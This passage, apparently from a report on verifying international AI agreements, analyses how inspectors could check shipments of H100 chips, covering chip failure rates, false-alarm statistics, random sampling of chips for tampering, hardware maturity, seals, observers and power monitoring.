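As an illustration, Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* assumes one failure per H100 every 50,000 hours. At that rate, 1,000 running chips would have about seven failures in 14 days. The rate at Meta appears lower. Shilov, writing for Tom's Hardware, reports 419 failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s, about half due to the chips or their memory. That is about one chip fault per 100,000 hours, or between three and four in the shipment. If every fault left a chip unreadable, an honest shipment would exceed the limit of eight about 24 percent of the time at the first rate and 0.7 percent at the second.

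Many faults are temporary. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, some repairs need only a reboot or a power cycle. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on training an open language model, lists badly seated cables among the problems found while testing two new clusters. The inspector should therefore reseat the cables, cycle the power and try another server before counting a chip as unreadable.

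Other faults are more serious. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examined two and a half years of errors on a large AI system and found that the most vulnerable hardware component was the GPU System Processor, which helps manage the chip. A fault there might keep a chip from answering the inspector even if its arithmetic circuits still work.

If a server won't start, the inspector can't read its eight chips, which uses up nearly the whole allowance. This may happen fairly often. When Microsoft's Azure cloud service built a cluster of more than 24,000 A100s, its tests rejected 10.36 percent of the servers, according to *SuperBench* (2024). The same share of this shipment would be 13 servers. But the tests also rejected servers that ran too slowly, and a slow server can still produce a signed reading. To read the chips from a server that won't start, the inspector needs a spare server that can take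 the eight-chip board.

### False alarms over many shipments

Small differences in the chip failure rate greatly change how many honest shipments fail. The table assumes that chips fail independently and counts a chip as failed only if it stays unreadable after several tries.

| Chips that stay unreadable | Average in a shipment of 1,000 | Chance of nine or more | Chance of at least one false alarm in 100 shipments |
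|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | About one in a million | 0.01% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 0.4% | About 30% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 7% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 10 | 67% | Almost certain |

Failures are not really independent, since one dropped pallet can ruin dozens of chips. Larger shipments are also harder to check. Hoffman and Smith (2026), in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, write that with more than 10,000 chips, a failure rate of 0.01 percent is "a daily guarantee". In a shipment of 10,000, a 0.1 percent failure rate would leave ten chips unreadable on average, while the limit would still be eight.

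Honest shipments are more likely to fail after long storage. Over 90 days, two unreadable chips are enough to exceed the limit, so if 0.1 percent of chips are unreadable, about 26 percent of honest 1,000-chip shipments would fail.

Unexplained starts accumulate in the same way. If one chip in 10,000 shows an extra mark for an innocent reason, such as a test that somebody forgot to declare, treating every such mark as a violation would lead to about ten false accusations over 100 shipments.

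In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya points out that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating or malfunction. If a cheat can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, deterrence weakens, but if the verifier treats every technical error as a deliberate violation, the agreement collapses. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms first, and to agree on stages of disclosure and investigation that end in a finding of either error or malice. The draft leaves it to readers to work out what those stages should be.

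The IAEA already investigates the cause of an alarm before reaching a verdict. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* explains that an alarm occurs when a measurement differs from the operator's report by more than a set threshold. For chips, the investigation could start with a second reading on a different host. The holder would then hand over its transport logs and the warehouse's electricity records. If these didn't settle the matter, a laboratory acceptable to both sides would examine the chip by a fixed date.

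A holder might refuse to cooperate at any stage. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring AI training through chip inspections, would treat refusal as a sign of guilt. Baker and colleagues write that an agreement could also define refusal as a procedural violation.

The parties also need to know how often chips normally fail before they can interpret a failed shipment. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the holder is cheating, and that half of all cheats would leave nine or more chips unreadable. If 0.3 percent of chips normally fail, finding nine or more unreadable raises the probability of cheating to about 94 percent. If 0.5 percent normally fail, the same finding raises it only to about 45 percent. The parties could measure the rate cheaply by running a few hundred trial journeys with observers on board.

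### Opening a sample of chips

Inspectors can read the count on every chip, but a holder who has physically altered a chip may be able to make it report a false count. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* argues that most hardware attacks damage a chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection. This is less certain for attacks through the power supply, which can be done without opening the chip's package. Looking for changes inside a chip can destroy it, so inspectors can check only a sample this way.

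If a holder has altered D of N chips and inspectors open n at random, the chance that they miss every altered chip is

P(miss) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. NAPPO, a plant protection organisation, uses an approximation that gives the sample size directly:

n = (1 − α^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

α is the acceptable chance of missing every altered chip, here 0.05. With ten altered chips among 1,000, n is 0.259 × 995.5, or about 258.

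Plant inspectors use these formulas to look for pests in a consignment. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) lists the results for different lot sizes. The table shows its results for a lot of 1,000 items, except for the first row, which was calculated from the formula.

| Share of chips altered | Number altered | Chips to open for a 95% chance of finding one |
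|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 29 |
| 5% | 50 | 57 |
| 2% | 20 | 138 |
| 1% | 10 | 258 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 450 |

When many chips are altered, the size of the shipment has little effect on how many chips need to be sampled. If 5 percent are altered, the sample never needs to exceed 59 chips, however large the shipment.

The parties still have to decide how many altered chips they want to be able to detect. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA sizes its samples to find at least one defective item if the defects add up to a significant quantity of material. For this shipment, the smallest number of chips that could exceed the limit is nine, and finding at least one of those nine would mean opening about 280 chips.

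A holder also needs time to alter the chips. By the earlier estimate, a holder with one workbench could alter 16 chips and still run more than 10²² FLOP within two weeks. Inspectors would have to open about 170 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 16. In 90 days, a holder with two workbenches could alter about 170 chips and run more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but inspectors would then need to open only 16 chips for the same chance of finding one. The same two numbers appear in both cases because swapping D, the number of altered chips, with n, the number opened, doesn't change the result of the exact formula. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a large violation, but inspectors must open many more chips to catch a small one.

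At the 2025 price, opening 258 chips would destroy about $8 million of hardware. It would also take one inspector about three months at 1,000 chips a year, the pace that *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* uses as a minimum. The sample must be larger if the laboratory misses some alterations. If it recognises only half of them, ten altered chips are as hard to find as five would be with perfect detection, and the sample grows from 258 chips to 450.

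Inspectors should draw the sample at random after the shipment arrives, so that the holder cannot predict it. Taking some chips from every crate helps if the altered ones are packed together. Inspectors can also open chips that look suspicious, such as the one with 20 unexplained marks, but the International Plant Protection Convention says that a sample chosen this way cannot support statistical conclusions about the rest. The Convention also rules out repeating a correctly drawn sample in the hope of a different result. The parties should include the same ban in their own rule, because a side that dislikes the first result will want another sample.

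### Matching the method to the hardware

Few of these checks are possible on the H100 as NVIDIA sells it.

| Hardware | What the chip can supply | What has to come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Chips as sold today | Signed identity and an unsigned running time | Proof that nobody could run or open the chips |
| Chips with new firmware | Signed count in spare fuses, and perhaps a licence lock | Protection against physical attack and against misuse of the firmware key |
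| Chips designed for the purpose | Count made by circuits that firmware can't bypass, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering | Occasional inspection and sampling |

New firmware could come fairly soon if Petrie's estimate of three to six months for a licence lock is right. A usage count might take longer because it depends on the chip's spare fuses. Both would still be subject to the chip's physical weaknesses.

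Protection against a state that cheats covertly would take longer. Scher and colleagues expect development to take two to five years, and deployment would add more time. They cite an estimate that new chips would take about four years to spread, but think that refitting existing chips could take one to two years if inspectors already know where the chips are. A secure processor attached to the accelerator might suit a refit, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that one version could be ready and tested in less than two years.

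In a 2026 review of 20 hardware mechanisms, Ansari found that those most needed for verifying a treaty, such as on-chip metering, are the least mature. Ansari estimates that the most critical mechanisms will take six to eight years or more, including deployment, and notes that nobody has built the leading metering designs or tested them against physical attacks. Of the verification methods in the review, Ansari rates only physical inspection as fully deployable today.

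These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and Ansari acknowledges that secret or proprietary projects may be further along. The ratings may also be too pessimistic for chips in transit. The meters in the review have to measure how much arithmetic a busy chip performs, while a meter for a transfer only has to record starts and running time reliably. It would be a simpler device but would need the same protection against tampering.

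### Seals, removed parts and observers

For today's chips, most of the evidence has to come from people and packaging. The unsigned running time is still worth reading because it would probably expose a careless firm. If the holder is hostile, the verifier has to show that nobody could have run the chips or tampered with them.

Seals can show whether someone opened a server or crate, and inspectors have long experience with them. In 2019 and 2020, the IAEA verified that 25,000 seals were intact, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). At one seal per server, 100 shipments like this one would need 12,500 seals.

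Each server should have its own seal, even if the crate has one too, because of the rule for uncleared chips. If an inspector finds a broken seal on one server, its eight chips count as 9.7 × 10²¹ FLOP and the shipment can still pass. If a single seal covers a rack of four servers, breaking it puts 32 chips in doubt and the shipment fails.

A sealed server must also have no usable external power or data connection, or the holder could run it without breaking the seal. Cankaya doubts that seals alone will give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, and treats them as one layer beneath guards and cameras.

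Removing parts makes a secret run slower to set up. Taking out power supplies or host processors achieves little, because a holder can buy others. The board that connects eight H100s is a better part to remove, since this type of H100 gets its power and data through it. The verifier could ship the boards separately and keep them until the chips arrive. But a holder with other H100 servers could use the boards from those. Detaching 1,000 chips is also laborious and risks damaging some of them. Removing the boards is probably too much trouble for a two-week journey, but it may be worthwhile before a long period in storage.

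Observers give the strongest assurance and cost little compared with the chips. Keeping two people on duty around the clock for 14 days would take 672 hours of work, which at $100 an hour is about $67,000, or 0.2 percent of the value of the chips. For 90 days it would be about 1.4 percent. Cankaya expects verification to be acceptable if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

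Finding enough observers is the harder problem. Keeping two on duty at all times takes about 8.4 full-time staff, so 100 shipments in transit or storage at once would need about 840. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. During the draft treaty's first 120 days, when many small lots of chips would be moving, the verifier would have to reserve observers for the largest shipments and rely on seals and surprise visits for the others.

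In a warehouse, an electricity meter can replace some of the other monitoring. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested ways to recognise training from a data centre's total power draw, even when the operator tries to hide it. In one test, the method flagged 68 percent of runs within an hour, 95 percent within three hours and all within six. A thousand H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in 2.8 hours, so an alarm might come only after the shipment had used its allowance, but long before it reached the level of a banned training run. A warehouse full of unplugged chips should be easier to monitor than a busy data centre, because any large, steady draw would need an explanation.
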